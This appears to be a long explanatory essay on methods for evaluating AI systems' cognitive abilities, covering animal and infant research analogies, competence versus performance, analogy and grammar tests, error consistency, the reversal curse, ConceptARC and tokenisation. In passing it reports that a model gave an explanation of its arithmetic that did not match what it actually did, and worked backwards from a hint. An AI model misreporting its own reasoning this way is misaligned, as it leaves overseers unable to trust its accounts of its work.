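Removing the trainer ruled out one kind of trick, but someone still had to ask the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst therefore varied what the questioner knew and what Hans could see. Neither should have mattered if Hans was doing the sums himself, but Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden from him. Pfungst concluded that people's expressions changed slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and that Hans had learned to stop at that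 moment. Even Pfungst couldn't hide these signs when he tried.

Language models can also pick up answers from the people who question them, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it worked backwards from a hint.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the story of Hans in a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. She argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from the study of animals and babies, and she wrote up the talk in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In 2026 Mitchell published an article in *AI Magazine* on the same six principles, which she illustrated in the talk with these cases:

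1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human traits. A baby's smile probably means that it is happy, but a similar expression on a monkey means terror.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design controls for other explanations, as Pfungst did.
3. Vary the questions. Lewis and Mitchell did this with puzzles about strings of letters, by changing the order of the alphabet.
4. Find out how the system gets its answers. Many young children can count aloud before they know what the numbers mean, so a correct count doesn't show that a child understands quantity. Mitchell's group asked AI models to explain their solutions to visual puzzles for a similar reason.
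5. Separate what a system can do from what it does on the test. Jean Piaget thought that babies under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. But they may know this and be unable to plan the search.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously. GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was an unlikely piece of text, which reflects its training to predict text.

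Mitchell's 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives another example of varied questions. In a math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The correct total is 190, because small kiwis still count, but a solver who subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems contained irrelevant details like this.

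Designing the right controls can take many years. In 2007, researchers reported that babies prefer helpful characters. They showed babies a wooden circle with eyes that kept failing to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. The babies almost always reached for the triangle. The researchers had checked whether babies just liked upward movement, but in 2012 another group noticed that the circle also bounced when it reached the top. This group varied which scenes had bouncing, and the babies preferred the character from the scene where the circle bounced. When it bounced in both scenes, they chose each character equally often. In 2015, the researcher who led the original study replied that the new scenes may have made it harder to see what the circle was trying to do. In 2024, a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant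 preference for the helper.

Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth. One difficulty is that developers often replace a language model before researchers have finished debating it, whereas the babies of 2024 were much like those of 2007.

Mitchell also recommends work by Rane and colleagues, who apply principles from animal research to language models, using transitive inference as their case study. Transitive inference is the ability to work out that A is bigger than C from knowing that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. To test it in an animal, researchers can reward the animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then offer it B and D, which it has never seen together. A choice between A and E would prove little, because A was always the right answer and E was always wrong. But B and D were each right in one pair and wrong in another,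 so an animal that only remembered how often each brought a reward would have no reason to prefer either. A fair test of a language model would also use made-up things, because a model can answer correctly that an elephant is bigger than a mouse just because its training data contains that fact.

### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a nervous student who knows the material can perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers are quick to suspect that a language model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom consider whether a model with a bad score has the ability being tested. They describe three kinds of obstacle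 that can make a competent model fail.

Some tests require a skill besides the one they are meant to measure. To test whether a model can tell that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not, a researcher could show it both sentences and ask for the number of the better one, or compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that models often scored higher when the researchers measured probabilities. A model can be sensitive to grammar but bad at answering questions about it.

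A model may also get too little computation. People often solve a sum on paper that they can't do in their heads, and language models often do better when they write out a chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it chooses a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same weights throughout, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

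Finally, one process inside the model can interfere with another. Researchers trained small networks on arithmetic in which numbers restart from zero after reaching a limit, as on a clock. The networks developed a general method, but they had also memorised the answers to particular sums. These memories disrupted the networks' performance on new sums until further training removed them.

A model's defenders could explain away any failure like this. To be convincing, they need to name a particular obstacle and show that the model succeeds when they remove it without giving away the answer. Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct way to find out whether an obstacle caused the failure is to look inside the model.

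Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a system's success because its method differs from ours. For example, someone might say that Claude 3.5 Haiku can't really add because it doesn't carry the 1. Millière and Rathkopf would instead want to know how widely its method works. A network that had only memorised a long list of sums would fail on new ones, whereas a strange but general method would succeed. Knowing the mechanism is still useful because it makes it easier to predict where the system will fail.

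### Nested sentences

In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can follow one clause inside another. In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "are" goes with "keys" and "holds" goes with "man". English models were nearly perfect on sentences like this. The researchers then added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", and compared the probabilities the models gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb. When the other two nouns were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", the English models did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually preferring "hold" to "holds".

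People find these sentences hard too. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), by some of the same researchers, reports that people also made more errors when the inner clause was longer. But people still did better than chance, so Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grasp of grammar was brittle compared with ours.

Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the unfinished sentences. He therefore gave models two or eight example sentences before each test. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the larger of his two models then did better than people on almost all the nested structures, and both models improved significantly with eight examples. He noted that two examples contained less information than the people's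 instructions. Millière and Rathkopf add that models did well on more deeply nested sentences than people had faced in the experiments.

The examples may have taught the models the pattern instead of revealing an ability they already had, but the training and feedback could have taught the people too. A comparison can be fair even if learning happens during the test, as long as people and models have similar opportunities to learn. Lampinen's result therefore undermines the claim that people have an ability these models lack, but it doesn't show that models process the sentences the way we do.

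Linguists already make similar allowances for people. Most readers can't follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", although it is grammatical and means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse died. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) explains that linguists treat this as a failure of performance rather than a gap in people's knowledge of grammar. It would be unfair to allow this explanation for people and rule it out for models in advance.

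The English models that Lakretz and colleagues tested date from the time of GPT-2 (2019) and are now mostly of historical interest. Later models have different difficulties. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used 9,720 questions about 360 nested sentences, which described both plausible and implausible events. Models that reason before answering were more accurate, but their written reasoning suggested that they sometimes chose a plausible meaning over the one the grammar required. The 2025 comparison in which people averaged 28.3 per cent found that many models had relatively more trouble with "garden-path" sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong interpretation, than with doubly nested ones. It suggests that models do better on nested sentences because their working memory is larger than people's.

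### A scrambled alphabet

Another dispute is about analogies. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "pqr" change to? Most people would say "pqs", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or surpassed average human performance on several kinds of analogy, including puzzles like this one.

Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 was relying on patterns from its training data, which must have contained the ordinary alphabet many times. They made new versions of the letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. Suppose the alphabet begins x, l, p, r, w, k. If "xlp" changes to "xlr", then "prw" should change to "prk", because k comes after w. A solver who mistakenly uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "prx". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational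 Models of Analogy* (2026) describes their tests of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 136 people. The people did significantly better than any of the models, and even small changes to the alphabet made the models much worse. Some of the models' wrong answers followed a simpler rule, such as always replacing the last letter with the same character.

Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles also test counting. To find the letter after w, the solver has to find w's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models at the time were poor at counting positions unless they could run a computer program. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet and run a finger along it.

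A useful control would be to ask the model only which letter comes after w. If it could answer reliably but still failed the analogy, trouble with counting would be a poor explanation for the failure. If it couldn't, failing the analogy would be little evidence about its ability to reason by analogy. Letting the model use a program would remove the counting difficulty but would also change what is being tested. Burnell and colleagues would accept the use of a program for a system with built-in tools, but Lewis and Mitchell's claim was about the models themselves.

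All three GPT models are now several generations old, so neither side's results describe current AI systems. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two more recent models with the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both could usually make changes like "abc" to "abd", but they did worse when the first letter had to move back, as in "bcd" to "acd". One of them got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time, although it always copied the last letter correctly. This suggests that it could identify which part to keep but often failed to find the replacement. The other model has only about four billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger systems. They also don't settle the argument about scrambled alphabets, because the test used the ordinary one.

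### Should AI systems take human tests?

Some researchers think that AI systems shouldn't take tests designed for people, and that researchers should develop tests specifically for AI instead. Psychologists develop a test by checking what its scores mean in a particular human population, and those checks don't establish what the scores mean for a language model. On this view, it is a mistake to call a model's score a measure of its "intelligence". But researchers could also check what scores on human tests mean for AI systems, and a test made for AI would need the same checks.

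Interest in moving away from human comparisons is nevertheless growing. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a news item from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an August article in *Science* that calls for a fundamental change in how people evaluate AI. According to the article, the ideal of humanlike intelligence still influences discussion of AI, even though researchers largely abandoned the Turing test years ago.

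Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, because we know those best. They borrow the philosopher Ali Boyle's idea of an "investigative kind", a category that guides what researchers look for without setting requirements that every mind must meet. A researcher might look for human memory in a language model and find something that stores information differently, then revise the category and design a better test. Millière and Rathkopf expect that repeating this process could eventually produce new categories for machine abilities, some quite unlike the human ones researchers started with.

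## What do AI systems' errors reveal about how they work?

A pupil who works out 52 − 17 as 45 has probably subtracted the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. The correct answer, 35, would reveal much less about the pupil's method, because every sound method gives 35. Researchers use similar reasoning to compare AI systems with people. If two systems score equally well but make different mistakes, they probably work differently. This comparison requires only the systems' answers, so researchers can make it even when developers keep an AI system's weights private.

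### Measuring shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this idea into a measure called error consistency. Two observers look at the same images, and they agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. The measure compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

Error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

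Suppose each observer is right about 90 per cent of the images. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the images and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they agree on 0.82 of the images, their error consistency is 0. If they agree on 0.94, it is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. Out of 100 images, they would both have missed the same seven, and each would have missed three others alone.

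Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret the error consistency of two equally accurate observers as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, while responding independently the rest of the time.

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency in an experiment in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Some images were outlines or silhouettes, and others combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the images with mixed shapes and textures, the average error consistency was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a similarly low consistency with people, at 0.066. But the error consistency between CORnet-S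 and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

Error consistency can mislead when one observer is much more accurate than the other. An observer who never makes a mistake has an error consistency of 0 with everyone else, whatever method they use. Klein and colleagues also found that many published values were quite uncertain because the experiments had used too few images. Their reanalysis of results for 52 networks still showed that people agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, but it could not determine which networks were the most humanlike.

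Imagen, an image generator that can also classify pictures, had an error consistency with people of 0.31, a record at the time. Researchers speculated that learning to generate images had made its vision more humanlike. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noted that Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures for a network that doesn't generate images, its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Human vision also loses fine detail when an image appears only briefly, so the blurred pictures were closer to what people's brains had received.

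More than half of the gap had therefore come from the network's input rather than from how the network processed it. The network's accuracy also fell from 78 per cent to the human average of 72 per cent. Wolff and colleagues think this reflects a real trade-off, since a machine that recognises images better than people must be using features that people don't. The gap hasn't closed for vision models in general. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for a range of newer models on its own set of distorted images.

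### Changes that people can't see

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify it. To create one of these adversarial images, a program can calculate how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would affect the network's score for a wrong category, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. In the best-known example, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 58 per cent confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence, though both look like the same panda to people.

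Tiny changes to a picture may fool a network because it has learned useful patterns that people don't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) provides evidence for this explanation. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures so that a network would misclassify them, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. But a new network trained only on these pictures recognised ordinary, unaltered cats and dogs far more often than chance. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

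On this account, the network that calls a panda a gibbon is relying on a real pattern that someone has tampered with. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that a pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact of how the data were produced. For example, if the dog pictures in a collection tended to come from one kind of camera, traces left by the camera would help to identify dogs, but only in that collection. He argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts before they can say which of a network's strange patterns are worth learning from. Adversarial images are good evidence that a network's method differs from ours, but weaker evidence that it is worse.

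### Facts that work in one direction

Language models make some strange errors, such as failing to recall a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the description came before the name in training, as in this example, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, the model failed in the other direction. Given a description, it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

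The same thing seems to happen with real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of various celebrities, and it succeeded for 79 per cent of them. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. When they gave it the parents it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

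A language model may fail to reverse a fact it learned in training, even though it easily reverses one that appears in its context window. For example, it may name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but be unable to name her son. In a person, this error would suggest a failure to understand what a mother is. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to trace the model's error to the order in which models read and produce text, not to a failure to understand inverse relations. Models trained on both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

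The reversal curse therefore still exists in principle, but developers can work around it. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on facts in only one order leaves the weights needed for the reverse order at zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on questions that asked for facts in the reverse order.

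Removing the error doesn't necessarily make the mechanism more humanlike. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) suggests that models trained to answer in both directions store each direction as a separate entry, rather than one fact they can use either way. People also recall some things more easily in one direction, such as the alphabet. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". All ravens are birds, for example, but not all birds are ravens, so a model that reversed every statement would be worse.

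### A preference for likely answers

Researchers found most unhuman errors by accident and explained them afterwards. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict them instead. They compared language models to Clark's nutcrackers, birds that hide thousands of seeds and have to find them months later. A biologist who knew this would expect nutcrackers to have an excellent memory for places, and they do. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

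GPT-4 was tested on decoding messages in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. It decoded 51 per cent correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. For example, it could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong answer when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

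Ciphers that move letters by 12 places are much rarer online than those that move them by 13. Given a 12-place cipher, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who miscounted along the alphabet would produce a misspelt word, whereas GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence with a completely different meaning. This suggests that it was partly guessing what a sentence of that shape would say.

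In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for first letters, though it used far more tokens for second letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) also found that models handled simple ciphers better when the hidden text was English than when it was nonsense.

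These figures are out of date, since current models are much stronger and can often write a short program to decode a cipher. But developers still pretrain language models to predict text, so there is still reason to expect the effect. It may now appear only on harder tasks, or as longer reasoning instead of wrong answers, as it did with o1's acronyms.

A preference for likely answers might also explain why some models subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis. School word problems normally use every number they mention, so subtracting the five is a likely next step even though it makes no sense. If so, the error isn't especially alien. French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, and many of the children added the numbers and answered 36.

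### Right answers from the wrong rules

Correct answers can also hide a difference in method. ConceptARC is a set of 480 visual puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. When *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced the puzzles, people did much better than any machine.

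Two years later, some models had caught up. In a study from Melanie Mitchell's group, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three of them and asked them to state the rule as well as draw the new grid. The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text with a number for each colour, and they could write and run Python programs. People saw only images.

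| | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Intended rule stated, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 73% | about 7% | no full data |

The fourth column refers to text puzzles for the models and image puzzles for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and choose the second smallest. This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but it relied on numbers that the designers had assigned to the colours arbitrarily. Gemini also used the colour numbers in a puzzle where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. It sorted the shapes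 by size and then by colour number and removed the first two, which worked on the examples but failed on the new grid.

The comparison with people is uncertain, partly because about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would have been about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also had no colour numbers to distract them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as text, but nobody has tested this.

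It is also unclear whether the models used the rules they stated. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 also matched its answer of 95, although it hadn't carried anything.

The scores overstate the models' grasp of these concepts in text but understate it in images. With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, so many of their failures came from trouble with seeing or drawing rather than from failing to find the rule.

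In a newer and stricter test, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few, and gave them to models with publicly available weights. The best model got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. A model that had found the right rule for a puzzle and could apply it reliably would have solved all ten.

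Mondorf and colleagues also examined patterns of activity inside the models. Puzzles that produced similar patterns tended to share an operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, more than an intended concept, such as "inside and outside". By contrast, a person asked to sort the puzzles into the 16 concepts chose the intended one 97 per cent of the time, but the person had a list of those concepts and the models didn't. People could also easily group puzzles by what happens to the objects, so this way of grouping them is hardly alien.

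### Mistakes that systems share

Image networks make mistakes more like one another's than like ours, and language models also share many mistakes with one another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

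Random choice is a weak baseline, though. Test writers try to make the wrong answers tempting, so people who get a question wrong would probably also agree more than a third of the time. Some of the agreement may not involve mistakes at all. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it examined had answered the same 160 questions "incorrectly", out of a set of over 12,000. In some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed.

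These results show that language models resemble one another, but not how far they differ from people, because nobody gave people the same questions. The resemblance matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Voting among different models can therefore fail to remove the mistakes they share, as voting among copies of one model can.

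Other errors are humanlike. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. But the argument is invalid, which is obvious if "roses" is replaced with "cats". Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues reported in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022) that language models also judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable. More recent reasoning models seem to make a similar error when they choose a plausible meaning for a nested sentence over the one its grammar requires.

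Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. A person might accept the argument about roses because checking the logic takes effort and the conclusion already seems fine. A language model might accept it because statements that follow the word "so" are usually true in its training text. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different procedures but always produce the same result. They treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for two systems to share a strategy. Calling them necessary assumes that both systems received the same input, but the people and networks looking at pictures received slightly different inputs.

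### Uneven abilities

AI systems' abilities look "jagged" when judged by what people find difficult, because tasks that are equally easy for us can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Human abilities would look just as jagged to someone who judged difficulty by what a pocket calculator can do, since people can recognise a friend's face in an instant but need pencil and paper to multiply two three-digit numbers.

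The errors above suggest several reasons for this. Training may have covered one version of a task much more often than another, as with the two formulas for 328, or presented facts in only one order. The form of the input also matters. The model o3 solved about 76 per cent of the ConceptARC puzzles as text and 29 per cent as images, and models miscount the letters in a word partly because they receive text as tokens. These causes have little in common, so there's no reason to expect a single weakness to explain all the errors.

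More training has reduced many of these errors, and it can do so without changing the method that produced them. A developer can add reversed facts to the training data, give the model practice on rare tasks, or give it a tool that runs programs. So a particular mistake is poor evidence about what AI systems will be unable to do next year, but better evidence about which kinds of success to trust now. When a person solves a hard problem, we can usually assume they can solve easy ones in the same subject. With a language model, the easy problems need to be tested too, preferably in more than one version.

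## What does an AI system perceive?

The model o3 solved far more ConceptARC puzzles when they were presented as text than as images, so what a system can do depends partly on the form of its input. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) thought the same about animals. He used the word *umwelt* for the world as an organism can perceive and act on it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (von Uexküll, 1934), he compares an animal to a gourmet who picks only the raisins out of a cake.

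### The world of a tick

Von Uexküll's best-known example is the female tick, which is blind and deaf. After mating, she climbs a twig and waits for a mammal to pass. He describes three signals, each of which leads to one action. The smell of butyric acid, which comes from mammals' skin, makes her let go of the twig. The touch of hair makes her run about, and the warmth of bare skin makes her start to bore into it. He adds that she climbs back up if she lands on something cold, and that in experiments ticks would drink any liquid at the right temperature.

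He called this loop of perceiving and acting a functional cycle. A signal prompts an action, and the action changes what the animal perceives next. When the tick drops, for example, the touch of hair replaces the smell of butyric acid as the signal.

Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, define the idea mathematically. Two states of the world are the same for an agent if they would lead to the same inputs, or the same probabilities of inputs, whatever the agent did. This sorts all possible states into classes, and the agent can make a distinction only if it doesn't separate states in the same class.

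Suppose the thing under the twig is a deer, a dog or a cold rag that smells of butyric acid. While she is on the twig, the tick can't tell which it is. If she drops, she can tell either animal from the rag by its warmth, but suppose no action lets her tell the deer from the dog. Her classes are then {deer, dog} and {rag}. Her umwelt includes the difference between an animal and a rag, which she can discover only by acting, but not the difference between a deer and a dog. Ay and Löhr don't assume that making a distinction involves any conscious experience.

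### How a language model receives text

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model never receives letters. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, originally a data compression method. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most common adjacent pair into a new token.

A tiny collection of text might contain "berry" five times, "ferry" three times, "her" twice and "dry" once. The pair "e" and "r" occurs ten times, more than any other, so the program joins it first and then counts again.

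| Round | Most common pair | Count | berry | ferry | her | dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | b e r r y | f e r r y | h e r | d r y |
| 1 | e + r | 10 | b er r y | f er r y | h er | d r y |
| 2 | r + y | 9 | b er ry | f er ry | h er | d ry |
| 3 | er + ry | 8 | b erry | f erry | h er | d ry |
| 4 | b + erry | 5 | berry | f erry | h er | d ry |

After four rounds, "berry" is a single token. If the seven original letters are numbered 1 to 7 in order of appearance, the four new tokens are numbered 8 to 11. The model receives "berry" as 11 and "ferry" as 5 followed by 10. It uses each number to look up a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The number 11 doesn't indicate that the word has five letters, that two of them are r's, or that it rhymes with "ferry".

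Real tokenisers work the same way on a much larger scale. GPT-4's has about 100,000 tokens. Tokenisers often start with the 256 possible bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, so they can handle any writing system. The same word can become different tokens if it starts with a capital letter or has no space before it.

### Counting letters and adding digits

In 2024, chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as two. People can look at the word and count, but a model that receives it as one or two tokens has to rely on what it learned in training about how those tokens are spelt. Similarly, most people asked how many e's there are in 77 have to spell out "seventy-seven" to find that there are four.

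On Ay and Löhr's definition, the letters remain in the model's umwelt after tokenisation. Different spellings produce different numbers, so anyone with the tokeniser's list could recover every letter. But the model doesn't receive that list, so it has to learn the spellings from other evidence.

The training data contains plenty of evidence of how tokens are spelt, including dictionaries, rhymes and words that people have spelt out letter by letter. Misspellings help too, because the tokeniser cuts them into different pieces. In 2022, Ayush Kaushal and Kyle Mahowald found that a simple program could often tell from a token's vector whether the token contained a particular letter. They thought variation in how tokenisers cut related words was one source of this knowledge. But Lukas Edman and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the models they tested could spell their tokens but had trouble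 with tasks such as swapping two letters.

Models can now get around much of the problem. If a model writes "b, e, r, r, y" in its chain of thought, each letter becomes a separate token that it can count. An agent can also run a short program. The tokeniser still makes these tasks harder, but for stronger models this more often means extra work than a wrong answer, as with o1's acronyms.

Numbers cause a similar difficulty. GPT-4's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while 678 stays whole. To add the two numbers, the model has to treat the token 123 as 12,300 but the token 678 as 678. With a comma, 12,345 splits into the digit groups 12 and 345, so 345 lines up with 678. Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added more accurately when the numbers had commas. The arithmetic was the same, so at least some of the mistakes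 came from how the tokeniser split the numbers. Some developers avoid the problem by making every digit a separate token.

### Models that read bytes

If tokens cause the trouble with spelling, models that read raw bytes should have less of it. In 2022, Google researchers reported that ByT5, a byte-reading model, handled misspelt text better than a similar token-based model and did better on tasks that depend on spelling and pronunciation.

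Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, from late 2024, reads bytes and gathers them into groups, which are longer where the next byte is easy to predict. On Edman and colleagues' tests, it spelt words almost perfectly. It scored about 54 per cent overall, while a comparable model with tokens scored about 28 per cent. Tokens therefore seem to cause much of the difficulty, but they can't explain why the byte-reading model still failed nearly half the tests.

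Most developers have kept tokens because bytes make the input several times longer, which takes more computing. Reading bytes differs from seeing letters. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical to people but have different bytes, so a model can tell them apart when a human reader can't. The letter O and the digit 0 look alike, but their bytes don't reflect the resemblance.

### Images and sound

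AI systems commonly process images by cutting them into square patches. An early version, the Vision Transformer of 2020, cut 224 × 224 pixel images into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies these by learned weights to produce one vector, and adds information about the patch's position. A language model that accepts images can process vectors from patches alongside those from words.

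OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper measures the strength of different frequencies in overlapping slices of a recording, with a new slice starting every hundredth of a second. It then combines neighbouring slices, so 30 seconds of sound become 1,500 vectors. The human ear also separates sound by frequency, so Whisper's first step is less alien than tokenisation.

Von Uexküll described an eye as laying a mosaic over the world. An animal can't see differences within one tile, so a fly, whose eye has fewer tiles than ours, sees a coarser world. An image model also divides a picture into patches, but the vector for each patch can preserve much of the detail inside it. More detail may disappear earlier, when a program shrinks the picture to fit the model. Two photographs that differ only in fine print can then become identical inputs, which the model can't tell apart by reasoning. Similarly, a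 voice assistant that first turns speech into text can't use tone of voice to tell whether "fine" was sarcastic, because the text doesn't preserve tone, and the model can't recover it as it can the letters inside a token.

Models also miss things in images that people see at once. In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models simple tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. Their average accuracy was less than 60 per cent. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues showed newer models altered versions of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, or an animal with an extra leg. The models counted correctly about 17 per cent of the time, and most often gave the usual number.

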